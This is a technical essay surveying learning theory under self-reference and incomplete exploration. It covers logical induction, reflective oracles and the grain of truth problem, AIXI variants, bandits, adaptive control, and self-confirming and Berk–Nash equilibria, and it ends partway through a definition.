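Some forecasts are about the forecaster's own forecasts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of π is a 7. The program is itself a computation, so mathematical statements can also describe the probabilities it assigns.

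The program treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The program satisfies the "logical induction criterion" if no trader whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Many good properties follow from this criterion alone. For instance, the prices of an easily described series of statements can't be persistently too high, because a trader could then make unlimited profits by selling them.

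To set each day's prices, the program first combines its traders into one, with budgets that limit how much each can lose. The combined trader's orders depend continuously on the prices, so there is a continuous adjustment that raises the price of whatever it would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit.

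This is defensive forecasting with many prices at once. A computer can find only an approximate fixed point, but Garrabrant and colleagues approximate it closely enough that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Its total gains therefore can't exceed one dollar.

Suppose the market trades a new statement each day: "Today's price of this statement is below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1, so traders want to buy. If the price is 90 cents, the statement is false, so they want to sell. Their orders vary continuously with the price, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 80 cents as the days pass, until traders can't tell which side it will fall on.

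The statements also have to be true about 80% of the time. If more were true in the long run, a trader who bought one every day for about 80 cents would make unlimited profits, and if fewer were true, a seller would. Strictly, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning to 80%. As with the conjuror, the price must be slightly below the threshold on most days and slightly above it on the rest.

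The same blurring affects how far the program trusts its future beliefs. Suppose a statement will be true if the program's price for it next month is below 50 cents. Conditional on that price being *exactly* 50 cents, the program now gives the statement a probability near zero, which is correct. Conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents, the probability is roughly 50%. In ordinary cases, the program expects its later beliefs to be better than its present ones.

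The criterion doesn't determine the price of a self-fulfilling statement. "Today's price of this statement is above 50 cents" is true at a price near $1 and false at a price near zero, and traders can't profit at either price. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the program, though computable, uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, with weak bounds on how long that takes.

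### The grain of truth problem

An agent that makes decisions has to predict what would follow from its actions, including how other learners would respond. Usually, this is done by including the true world in the agent's hypothesis class. That is difficult when the world contains other learners whose hypothesis classes must include the agent.

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player has a prior over the other players' strategies, updates it, and plays the strategy with the highest expected payoff. If each prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a "grain of truth", play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. But these strategies are themselves best responses to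 beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to build a class of strategies that is broad enough to be interesting and still includes the best responses to beliefs about its own members.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small example from Kalai and Lehrer. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player always does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains one strategy for each round number *t*, which cooperates until round *t* or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that never defects first but defects forever once the other player does. A player who expects its opponent to start defecting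 in round 20 may do best to start in round 19, and the strategy that does so is also in the class. After any defection, every strategy in the class defects forever, and the best response is to do the same. The class therefore contains its own best responses, but a player who considers only these strategies gives no weight to an opponent who forgives.

Adding the missing strategies one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why with two agents. Adding agent 1's strategy to the class that agent 2 considers changes agent 2's beliefs and may change its best response. That new response may be missing from the class that agent 1 considers, and adding it there may change agent 1's strategy again. Including every possible strategy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and a prior can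 give positive weight to only countably many. The class of all computable strategies is countable, but the best response to a prior over all of them may not be computable, just as AIXI isn't. John Nachbar, and later Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved impossibility results that suggested no interesting class would work.

### Reflective oracles

Matching pennies shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other's choice by running the other's program, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither finishes.

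In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way to stop this regress. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A *reflective* oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 on input *x* greater than *p*?" The oracle always answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and always answers no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

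The random answers block the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. A constant answer would be false, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if it always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50%, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability equals the threshold. If the threshold is 80% instead, the oracle must answer no 80% of the time.

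A program can query the oracle with many values of *p* to narrow down a probability as far as it likes. It can't establish that the probability *equals* some threshold, which a fully contrary program would need to do. Some programs may never finish, so their probabilities of outputting 0 and 1 add up to less than 100%. The oracle assigns the missing probability to the two outputs in some consistent way and bases its answers on the resulting probabilities.

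This resembles the 80-cent statement, but the world has different access to the forecast. With defensive forecasting, the contrary machine reads the exact forecast, and the forecaster is calibrated without ever being right. A world with a reflective oracle can consult the predictor only through the oracle, so its outcome is truly random and an accurate probability exists. Using the oracle therefore replaces the contrary machine in the class of possible worlds with one that can't read the exact forecast. This doesn't help someone who must publish an exact number for a real machine to read.

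### What reflective oracles make possible

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to solve the grain of truth problem for a large class of strategies, namely every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all computable ones. They show in three steps that the class also contains its own best responses.

1. If the game is computable and all the other players' strategies are in the class, a program with the oracle can estimate what any player will observe after any action, to whatever precision it needs.
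2. The program can therefore estimate the value of each action. It might never discover that two values are exactly equal, so it can't simply wait until one action is clearly better. Instead it builds a second program that outputs "A" with probability (value of A − value of B + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 50%. If A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 60%, so the oracle answers yes and the player chooses A. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and either action is optimal.
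3. The class contains a single strategy that gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other given strategy in the class gives it. A player can use it as a prior over its opponents. This is the dominance property behind Solomonoff's bound, so the player's predictions converge to the truth.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that Bayesian players with such priors come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game they know and repeat forever. An earlier version of the work, from 2016, claimed that the theorem's conditions could be met, but Wyeth and colleagues say it neither stated the problem quite correctly nor proved the claim.

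In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. A Bayesian always has a best response that isn't random, but that response may lie outside the class. When a player knows that its opponent is equally likely to choose heads or tails, the two actions have exactly the same value, and the oracle breaks the tie at random. This tie-breaking makes the players' beliefs about each other accurate.

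If the players don't know the game, a purely Bayesian player may think exploring is too dangerous. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. They prove that with some strategies of this kind, in any computable game, the probability that each player is within any given small amount of its best response approaches 100%.

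No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one. Nobody can tell when the guesses, or the strategies built on them, have settled. The players must also share a single oracle. When several outcomes would be self-consistent, the oracle in effect selects one, and every player's beliefs agree with it. I find this the least natural part of the solution, because it assumes some of the agreement that game theorists wanted to explain through learning.

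### Agents that predict their own actions

A simpler approach, without the oracle, is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the agent's whole history, so that it predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent "joint AIXI". Researchers had generally assumed that it would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

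The agent's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the problem is not realizable. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Their example is a very simple world where each observation copies the action just taken. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action, although a person would notice the pattern almost at once. The probability it assigns to the whole run of matches falls to zero as the run grows. AIXI's usual predictor, which takes the actions as given and predicts only the observations, keeps this probability above a fixed positive number.

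A small change to Solomonoff's predictor fixes much of this problem. The predictor gives some weight to programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 100%. If we rescale them to add up to 100% in every round, the predictor learns any deterministic computable world, whatever the actions are. Whether a similar result holds for random worlds is an open problem.

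The failure may also matter less in real use, where the agent would choose its own actions and might never choose the sequences that cause the failure. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would. They see reflective oracles as the better approach, since an agent that uses one faces a realizable problem. Such an agent can also be approximated in the limit, a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI. The main limitation, in their view, is that the approach still assumes unlimited computation.

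Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea of self-prediction much further. Their agents assign probabilities to "universes", each of which is a program that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. Such an agent can be uncertain about its own future behaviour and treat its actions as evidence about the world.

That changes how the agents behave towards one another. Suppose two copies of a program play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Standard game theory recommends defecting, because neither player's choice affects the other's. An agent that predicts itself may notice that its copy tends to do whatever it does, and cooperate because cooperating is evidence that the copy will too. This is evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for. Causal decision theorists reply that the copy's choice doesn't depend on yours, so you do better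 by defecting whatever the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues favor the evidential view and argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads to it. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, but a universe with two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. Solomonoff's prior therefore gives far more weight to the universe with the copies.

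For this to work, the class of universes must include ones that contain such agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that a reflective oracle achieves this. They also propose an alternative, the "reflective universal inductor", whose oracle answers whether a single predictor gives the next bit a probability greater than a given *p* of being 1. The predictor is a mixture over all the universes whose programs can consult this oracle, with a limit on how often they do so. The definition is circular, since the oracle describes a mixture of programs that depend on the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent solution always exists, and that the resulting predictor converges to the truth in every universe in the class.

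The new oracle has the advantage of giving no weight to the missing output of programs that never finish, whereas a reflective oracle shares it out arbitrarily. But all agents that use the new oracle must have the same prior, and the limit on questions means they can only plan a finite number of steps ahead, to a finite precision, improving both over time. The theorem guarantees that a suitable oracle exists, but doesn't require it to be computable. There may also be more than one oracle for the same prior, in which case the prior alone doesn't determine the agents' predictions.

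Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents plan further ahead and more precisely over time, the agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what happens under the policies the agents follow, but not necessarily about what would happen if they acted differently.

Agents that always plan the same number of steps ahead can do worse. Such an agent works out the best choices for those steps and judges everything after them by predicting its own behaviour. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, and conjectured that it would learn to act optimally for any reasonable hypothesis class. Meulemans and colleagues disprove this with a counterexample based on Leike's dogmatic priors. For some computable world and some choice of programming language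 for Solomonoff's prior, the agent never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the true world.

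## Evidence only about the actions taken

A hypothesis class that contains the true world doesn't guarantee good choices, even in problems far simpler than Self-AIXI's. Suppose a learner chooses between two options in every round. One is familiar and always gives a reward of 0.5. The other is new and gives either 0.6 every time or 0.3 every time. The learner considers these two possibilities equally likely, so it expects 0.45 from the new option. If it maximises its immediate reward, it never tries the new option, like the learner who never pulled lever B. There is a 50% chance that the new option is better, in which case the learner misses out on 0.1 every round forever.

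A learner that plans ahead does better. A single try reveals whether the new option is good or bad. With *n* rounds left, the learner gains 0.1 in each of them if the option is good, and loses 0.2 once if it is bad. The average gain is 0.05*n* − 0.1, so trying is worthwhile if at least three rounds remain.

Planning ahead does not fully solve the problem if rewards are random. Suppose the new option gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is either 60% or 30%. The learner values each round's reward 10% less than the previous round's. The new option is worth trying at first, but each failure makes the 60% hypothesis less likely. If the first three tries all fail, its probability falls to 16%. Another try would then lower the expected reward in that round by 0.153, while even knowing the true chance for certain would add only 0.142 to the expected value of later rewards. The learner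 therefore gives up by then at the latest, and it never returns because it gets no more evidence. When the true chance is 60%, the first three tries all fail 6.4% of the time, so a learner that makes no calculation errors still abandons the better option forever at least that often.

Economists call this incomplete learning. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price and chooses from a finite list of prices. Even if the shop follows the best possible policy, it may never find out which price is best.

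Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example with a continuous range of prices. At price *p*, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9*p* under one model of demand and 0.8 − 0.3*p* under the other. The best price is about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. If the seller gives the second model a probability of 2/3, the price with the highest expected revenue is 1. At that price the probability of a sale is 0.5 under both models, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's belief. The seller keeps charging 1 and loses about 8% of the maximum expected revenue if the first model is true, or 6% if the second is. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who starts with a different belief can also drift towards this price and stop learning there.

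In this example, the seller can fix the problem at little cost by avoiding prices near 1. The best price under either model is informative, so the seller gives up revenue only while still uncertain. Harrison and colleagues prove that a seller learns which model is true exponentially fast by always choosing prices at which the two models' predictions differ by at least some minimum amount. They also describe two modified versions of the short-sighted policy whose total expected loss stays below a fixed amount, however many customers come.

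### Beliefs that the data never contradict

The seller who charges 1 is right about everything that can be learned from the sales records. Game theorists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) introduced the concept for games with several players. Each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct on the path of play but may be wrong off it. Esponda and Pouzo connect the idea with the economist Frank Hahn, who in 1973 described equilibrium as a state in which learning is exhausted. They also distinguish self-confirming equilibrium from misspecification, because the players may have a correct model of the game and be wrong only about situations that never arise.

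Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the analysis of self-confirming policies*, apply the idea to a single decision-maker. In their example, a woman repeatedly bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and learns only whether she has won. The urn holds 45 black, 35 green and 10 yellow balls, but she doesn't know this. If she keeps betting on green, she wins 39% of the time, more than the third she would expect if the colours were equally common. The other 55 balls could be 28 black and 27 yellow, so she can reasonably think that green is the most common colour. But betting on black would win half the time. She may have tried black early on and stopped after an unlucky run.

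This outcome can occur even when the decision-maker is patient. She experiments more at first, but the value of further experiments falls to zero as her beliefs settle.

Some self-confirming policies are better than others. Battigalli and colleagues prove that if policies A and B are both self-confirming, and A reveals everything about the world that B would reveal, then A is at least as good as B. This is because someone who has followed A for a long time knows exactly how well B would do and still prefers A.

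Their main application is monetary policy. Suppose a central bank believes that higher inflation reduces unemployment, but in fact people come to expect the inflation and unemployment returns to its natural rate. The bank keeps inflation high and correctly predicts the resulting unemployment rate. It is wrong only about what would happen if it lowered inflation. The opposite error can also persist if a bank holds inflation at zero because it falsely believes that higher inflation would not reduce unemployment. Battigalli and colleagues think such errors are hard to correct by experiment, because a large experiment on an economy can be very costly and a small one may reveal little about the economy as a whole.

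### Controllers that see one number instead of two

Control engineers face the same problem when a controller learns about a machine while running it. Suppose *y* is how far a ship is off course and *u* is the rudder setting. One step later, the ship is off course by

*y*′ = *ay* + *bu* + noise,

where *a* is the share of the error that would persist without steering and *b* is the strength of the rudder. A simple controller sets *u* = −*ky*, so it steers against the error in proportion to its size. The number *k* is the gain. Substituting for *u* gives

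*y*′ = (*a* − *bk*)*y* + noise.

While the gain *k* stays the same, the learner can estimate only *a* − *bk* from the data. With *k* = 1, 40% of each error carries over to the next step for a ship with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, and also for one with *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1.0. The second ship's rudder is twice as strong, but no amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two ships.

Whether that matters depends on the controller's aim. Suppose the aim is to cancel the error completely, and the controller always acts as if its current estimates of *a* and *b* were right, which engineers call certainty equivalence. It then sets *k* to its estimate of *a* divided by its estimate of *b*, and predicts no carry-over. If its estimates are (1.4, 1.0), it sets *k* = 1.4. The true carry-over is 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.2, so the data contradict the estimates. The data match the prediction only when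 the true *a* − *bk* is zero, which means *k* = *a*/*b*, the right gain. Estimates of (1.8, 1.0) are both twice the true values, but they still give the correct gain of 1.8.

*On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) analyses a controller of this kind, which refits its model by least squares as it runs. *Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström, 1975) gives an example in which the controller assumes that *b* is 1 and ignores how noise in one step carries over to the next, which biases its estimate of *a*. But if the estimate settles at a value that keeps the system stable, successive outputs must be uncorrelated, and only the correct gain achieves this. In a simulation, the controller came very close to the best possible performance within 50 steps. By 1975 such a regulator had been steering a supertanker for more than a year. The theorems, however, assume that the estimates converge.

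The same argument works if the controller aims for some other fixed carry-over, say 30%. Any estimate that the data don't contradict then gives a gain that actually produces a carry-over of 30%. Polderman (1987), in *Adaptive Exponential Stabilization of a First Order Continuous-Time System*, proves the corresponding result for systems that change continuously. For such first-order systems, the only other control rule with this property ignores the estimates and always uses the same gain.

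Most aims lack this advantage. Suppose the controller also wants to limit rudder movement, so it tries to minimise the average of *y*² + *u*². With noise of variance 1, the best gain for the true ship is 0.624, which gives an average of 2.12. Now suppose the controller's estimates are *a* = 1.386 and *b* = 1. The best gain for a ship with those values is 0.972, which would leave a carry-over of 0.414. On the true ship, that gain leaves the same carry-over, 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.972 = 0.414. The controller therefore observes exactly what it predicted, including an average of 2.35, which is about a tenth higher than necessary.

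Polderman's *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (1986) shows that this is the usual case. Many wrong estimates would give the right gain, and many would fit the data, but with quadratic costs like these, typically no wrong estimate does both. A controller must therefore learn the true *a* and *b* to achieve the best gain. Kumar proved that even with only a few candidate models, a certainty-equivalent controller can settle on a wrong one, with a permanently higher cost.

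Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued that a controller's actions serve both to steer the system and to investigate it. He called the combined problem dual control. For example, the controller could briefly halve the gain from 1 to 0.5. The carry-over would then be 65% if the true pair is (0.9, 0.5) and 90% if it is (1.4, 1.0), so a short test would distinguish them. In principle, a dual controller works out how much each possible test would improve its later steering and weighs this against how much the test would disrupt its steering now. Åström describes the calculations as exorbitant. With just two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion possible histories over 20 steps. He calls the self-tuning regulators "nondual" because they learn only from whatever data their steering happens to produce.

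### A false fear that an ideal agent never tests

AIXI takes the value of information fully into account, but it can still explore too little. With a dogmatic prior, it follows a particular policy because it expects to lose all future reward if it deviates, and following the policy never tests that expectation. Leike and Hutter (2015) introduced these priors in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They show that, for any computable policy, there is a prior under which AIXI earns almost exactly what that policy would earn in every world.

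Another of their constructions, the indifference prior, works for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there are two actions, and the agent believes that a separate fair coin toss in each round decides whether the world receives its chosen action or the other one. Both actions then have the same value in every round, and nothing the agent learns about earlier tosses helps with later ones, so every policy is optimal according to its beliefs.

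Solomonoff's predictor is much less vulnerable, because a change of programming language adds at most a constant to its errors. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee is possible for AIXI. Ruling out their priors as contrived would require a principled account of which programming languages are natural, and nobody has found one. This applies even to the indifference prior, which, for an agent with a lifetime of 100 rounds, relies on a language with no programs of 100 bits or fewer.

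### Ways of exploring

The remedies all make the learner take some actions that look inferior. The simplest is to choose an action at random in a fixed share of rounds, but then the learner never stops losing payoff to exploration. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an online essay, describes a better version for bandits, problems in which each action's payoffs always have the same distribution. The learner usually takes the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If exploration declines slowly enough, the averages become accurate and the average regret falls to zero.

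Optimism is a more selective method, in which the learner judges each action by the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the evidence. In the opening example, it treats the new option as worth 0.6 and tries it. It then either gets 0.6 or finds out that the option yields only 0.3, in which case it loses 0.2 once.

With random payoffs, a standard version called UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*) to an action's average payoff, where *t* is the current round and *n* is the number of times the learner has tried the action. Suppose the new option has a 30% chance of paying 1, and the learner knows that the familiar one pays 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner needs about 460 tries of the new option to keep its average plus bonus below 0.5, which reduces the learner's expected total payoff by about 92. Over a million rounds, it needs about 690 tries, and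 the reduction is about 138. The bonus of a neglected action keeps growing, so the learner eventually tries it again, even after an unlucky start. For a fixed gap between the actions, the regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and no method that does well in every bandit problem of this kind can improve on that rate.

Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, reaches the same rate by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the learner's beliefs. In the opening example, the learner tries the new option with probability 1/2 in each round until it knows the option's payoff. If the option is the good one, this delay lowers the learner's total payoff by 0.1 on average.

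Thompson sampling also helps with dogmatic priors. An agent that gives a 1% probability to the world in which disobedience is harmless will draw that world about once in a hundred times, and will then disobey. Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the expected value of its policy approaches that of the best policy in any world to which the prior gives positive weight. Exploration can do lasting harm in a world where mistakes are permanent, but if the agent can recover from them, its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

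The same condition explains an apparent conflict between theorems. *Performance guarantees* calls a prior non-dogmatic if it gives every hypothesis some weight. If some method can learn every world in a class, then Bayes-optimal agents with such a prior also learn them all as they become more patient. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also gives every computable world some weight, but their result doesn't contradict this one, because no method can learn the class of all computable worlds. That class includes pairs of worlds in which the first action leads to permanent reward or permanent punishment, and the action rewarded in one world is punished in the other. In a bandit problem, where no single mistake is permanent, a sufficiently patient Bayesian explores enough without any special rule.

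In linear control, the simplest remedy is to add a little random noise to the rudder. The learner can then estimate *b*, and with it *a*, from the ship's response to the noise. A rough calculation gives the best amount of noise. Noise of variance *s*² adds regret proportional to *s*² in every step, or *s*²*T* over *T* steps. More noise also makes the estimates more accurate. The squared error in the gain is roughly 1/(*s*²*T*), and it adds a proportional amount of regret in each step, or about 1/*s*² over *T* steps. The sum *s*²*T* + 1/*s*² is smallest when *s*² = 1/√*T*, where it equals 2√*T*. Over 10,000 steps, the noise should have a variance of about 0.01, and each of the two terms is about 100, ignoring constant factors. More careful proofs confirm that regret of order √*T* is achievable, and that no method can improve on this rate in general when both *a* and *b* are unknown.

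Optimism also works for controllers. Campi and Kumar bias the estimates towards models that predict a low cost, and prove that a certainty-equivalent controller using these estimates achieves the best possible long-run cost. In the ship example, the wrong estimate (1.386, 1) predicted a cost of 2.35. The true pair (0.9, 0.5) fits the same data and predicts 2.12, so the bias favours it. Some other pairs that fit the data predict too low a cost, such as (0.608, 0.2), which predicts 1.54. If the controller adopts this pair and reduces the gain accordingly, 81% of each error carries over instead of the predicted 57%, so the controller has to revise its estimates.

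### Bets that are never settled

So far, a false belief about an untried action has survived because nobody tested it, but in a prediction market a trader can prevent the test. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) considers an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and values the money in proportion to its amount. The agent consults a market of the kind used in logical induction, where traders place conditional bets on what each choice would be worth. If the agent doesn't make a choice, the traders who bet on it get their stakes back.

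Suppose one trader starts with most of the money. It bets correctly on what taking $5 would be worth, and bets heavily that taking $10 would be worth nothing. The agent believes the market prices and takes $5. Because the agent didn't take $10, the false bet is cancelled, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in the next round. The market still satisfies the logical induction criterion, because no other trader can profit from a bet that is never settled. *FixDT* calls this the "futarchy hack", after futarchy, a proposal to let betting markets choose government policies.

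One commenter suggested forcing the market to give each choice at least a small probability before every decision. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes makes the choice. He added that in this example the agent could simply prove what $10 is worth. That answer doesn't help when the agent has to learn from experience what an action is worth.

Random exploration does settle the bets. If the agent takes any action whose probability would otherwise fall below 1%, the false bets start losing money, and the agent ends up taking the $10 at least 99% of the time. But the result of a random choice may not show what a deliberate one would earn. Garrabrant changes the example so that the agent receives the money it takes plus $100 times the probability that the market gave to its taking $5. The agent gets $105 if it takes $5 when the market is certain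 it will, but only $10 if it takes $10 when the market is certain of that. The market can't foresee when the agent will explore, so whenever the agent tries $10 at random, it gets $5 more than if it had taken $5. It therefore learns to take $10 and loses nearly all of the larger reward. Exploration correctly measures the effect of an unexpected choice, but the agent needs to know the effect of a policy that the market can predict.

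### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, change what a hypothesis can do. In their theory, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward from 0 to 1 for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates aren't higher on average than the rewards it receives.
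- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in these tests minus the total it promised, must fall without limit.

In the first version of the $5 and $10 problem, the rewards are 0.5 and 1. The agent always gets the promised reward when it follows the hypothesis "take $10 and get 1", so that hypothesis's record never falls below zero. The agent can reject it only a finite number of times, so the agent's own estimate must eventually stay at 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn 1 on average, so it takes the $10 in almost every round. A hypothesis that $10 is worth nothing can't prevent this, because in this theory a hypothesis gains influence only by promising more than the others, and the agent then tests that promise.

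An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids its promise, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n* for the *i*th hypothesis on the list. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so even a hypothesis that has lost all its wealth eventually gets another chance. But the allowances in each round shrink towards zero. Over 10,000 rounds, the allowances for all hypotheses add up to about 16, so the agent overestimates its reward by at most 0.0016 a round on average.

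In the opening example, suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 0.6 from the new option, which actually yields 0.3. To have the new option tested, it must outbid a hypothesis that promises 0.5 from the familiar option, so each test uses up between 0.2 and 0.3 of its allowance. Its allowance over 10,000 rounds is about 9.8, enough for roughly 30 to 50 tests. As with UCB, the tests become rarer but never stop.

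Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees a certain reward, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. The same holds for the average reward of an option whose payoffs are random, or only look random to anyone with limited computing power. For example, the agent learns to value a bet on a remote binary digit of π at 0.5, although a reasoner with unlimited computing power would calculate the digit.

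The theory doesn't require specifying what reward an untaken option would have given. This is useful when the world contains a prediction of the agent. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The agent therefore never gets a reward from choosing B. If it always chooses A, it gets 0.5 a round, the most it can get, but its regret is also 0.5 a round because B would seemingly have given 1. Alternating between the options lowers both its regret and its reward to 0.25 a round. An agent that meets Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions learns to choose A. Low regret is possible here if the agent can randomise unpredictably, but they find it implausible that rationality should require this.

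The guarantees hold only in the long run, and they cover the reward in the current round, not the action's effects on later rounds. The agent must also test a hypothesis infinitely often, but the tests need not be typical of other rounds. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can learn to cooperate if both test defection in the same rounds, even though each considers only the current round. Each then finds that defecting earns a low reward, although it would have earned a high one in any round in which the other agent cooperated. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can also come arbitrarily close to any other outcome that gives both players more than they could secure on their own, so the theory doesn't predict which of these outcomes they will reach.

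## Wrong models that choose their own data

The seller who charged 1 and the woman who kept betting on green could have learned the truth from better experiments, because it was among the possibilities they considered. A misspecified learner considers only false hypotheses. If it is Bayesian, it usually ends up believing the one closest to the truth. If it also chooses its own data, its behaviour helps determine which one is closest.

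### The closest hypothesis

An open-loop learner cannot influence which hypothesis is closest to the true distribution. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the learner's beliefs eventually concentrate on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution. On average, each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference between their divergences. For a fair coin, the hypothesis of 60% heads has a divergence of 0.020 nats per toss, and the hypothesis of 30% heads has 0.087. Over 1,000 tosses, the log odds move by about 67 in favour of 60%, give or take 20, so the learner becomes practically certain of the 60% hypothesis.

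If two hypotheses tie for the best fit, beliefs may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a fair coin and a learner that considers only two possibilities, 25% heads and 75% heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each tail cuts them to a third, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. This difference is a random walk, which reaches every value, positive and negative, again and again. The learner therefore swings forever between near certainty of 75% and near certainty of 25%. If it starts with equal weights on the two hypotheses, it has a 96% chance of being more than 99.8% sure of one of them after 10,000 tosses.

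A more cautious learner would do better here. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies a learner that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the Bayesian update, for example 1/*n* of the way after the *n*th observation. The paper proves that this learner's forecasts converge to those of the best mixture of its hypotheses, whereas a Bayesian's converge to those of the best single hypothesis. In the coin example, the best mixture gives equal weight to 25% and 75%, so the forecast converges to the correct value of 50%. The proof covers only open-loop data.

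When there is a continuum of hypotheses, a learner can sometimes settle on one explanation even though another fits equally well. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker with an unsuccessful career. She can explain it by a lack of any ability, whatever her circumstances, or by some ability that her circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the first requires one coincidence, while the second requires two. After *n* observations, the hypotheses that still fit well cover an area proportional to 1/√*n* around the first explanation and only 1/*n* around the second, so she comes to believe the first.

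### Berk–Nash equilibrium

When the learner acts, a hypothesis can fit the results of one action well and those of another badly. What matters then is its average divergence, which weights each action by how often the learner takes it. Actions that the learner never takes have no weight. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use this average to define a steady state. A set of action frequencies is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

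1. Given the belief, every action that the learner takes with positive frequency has the highest expected payoff.
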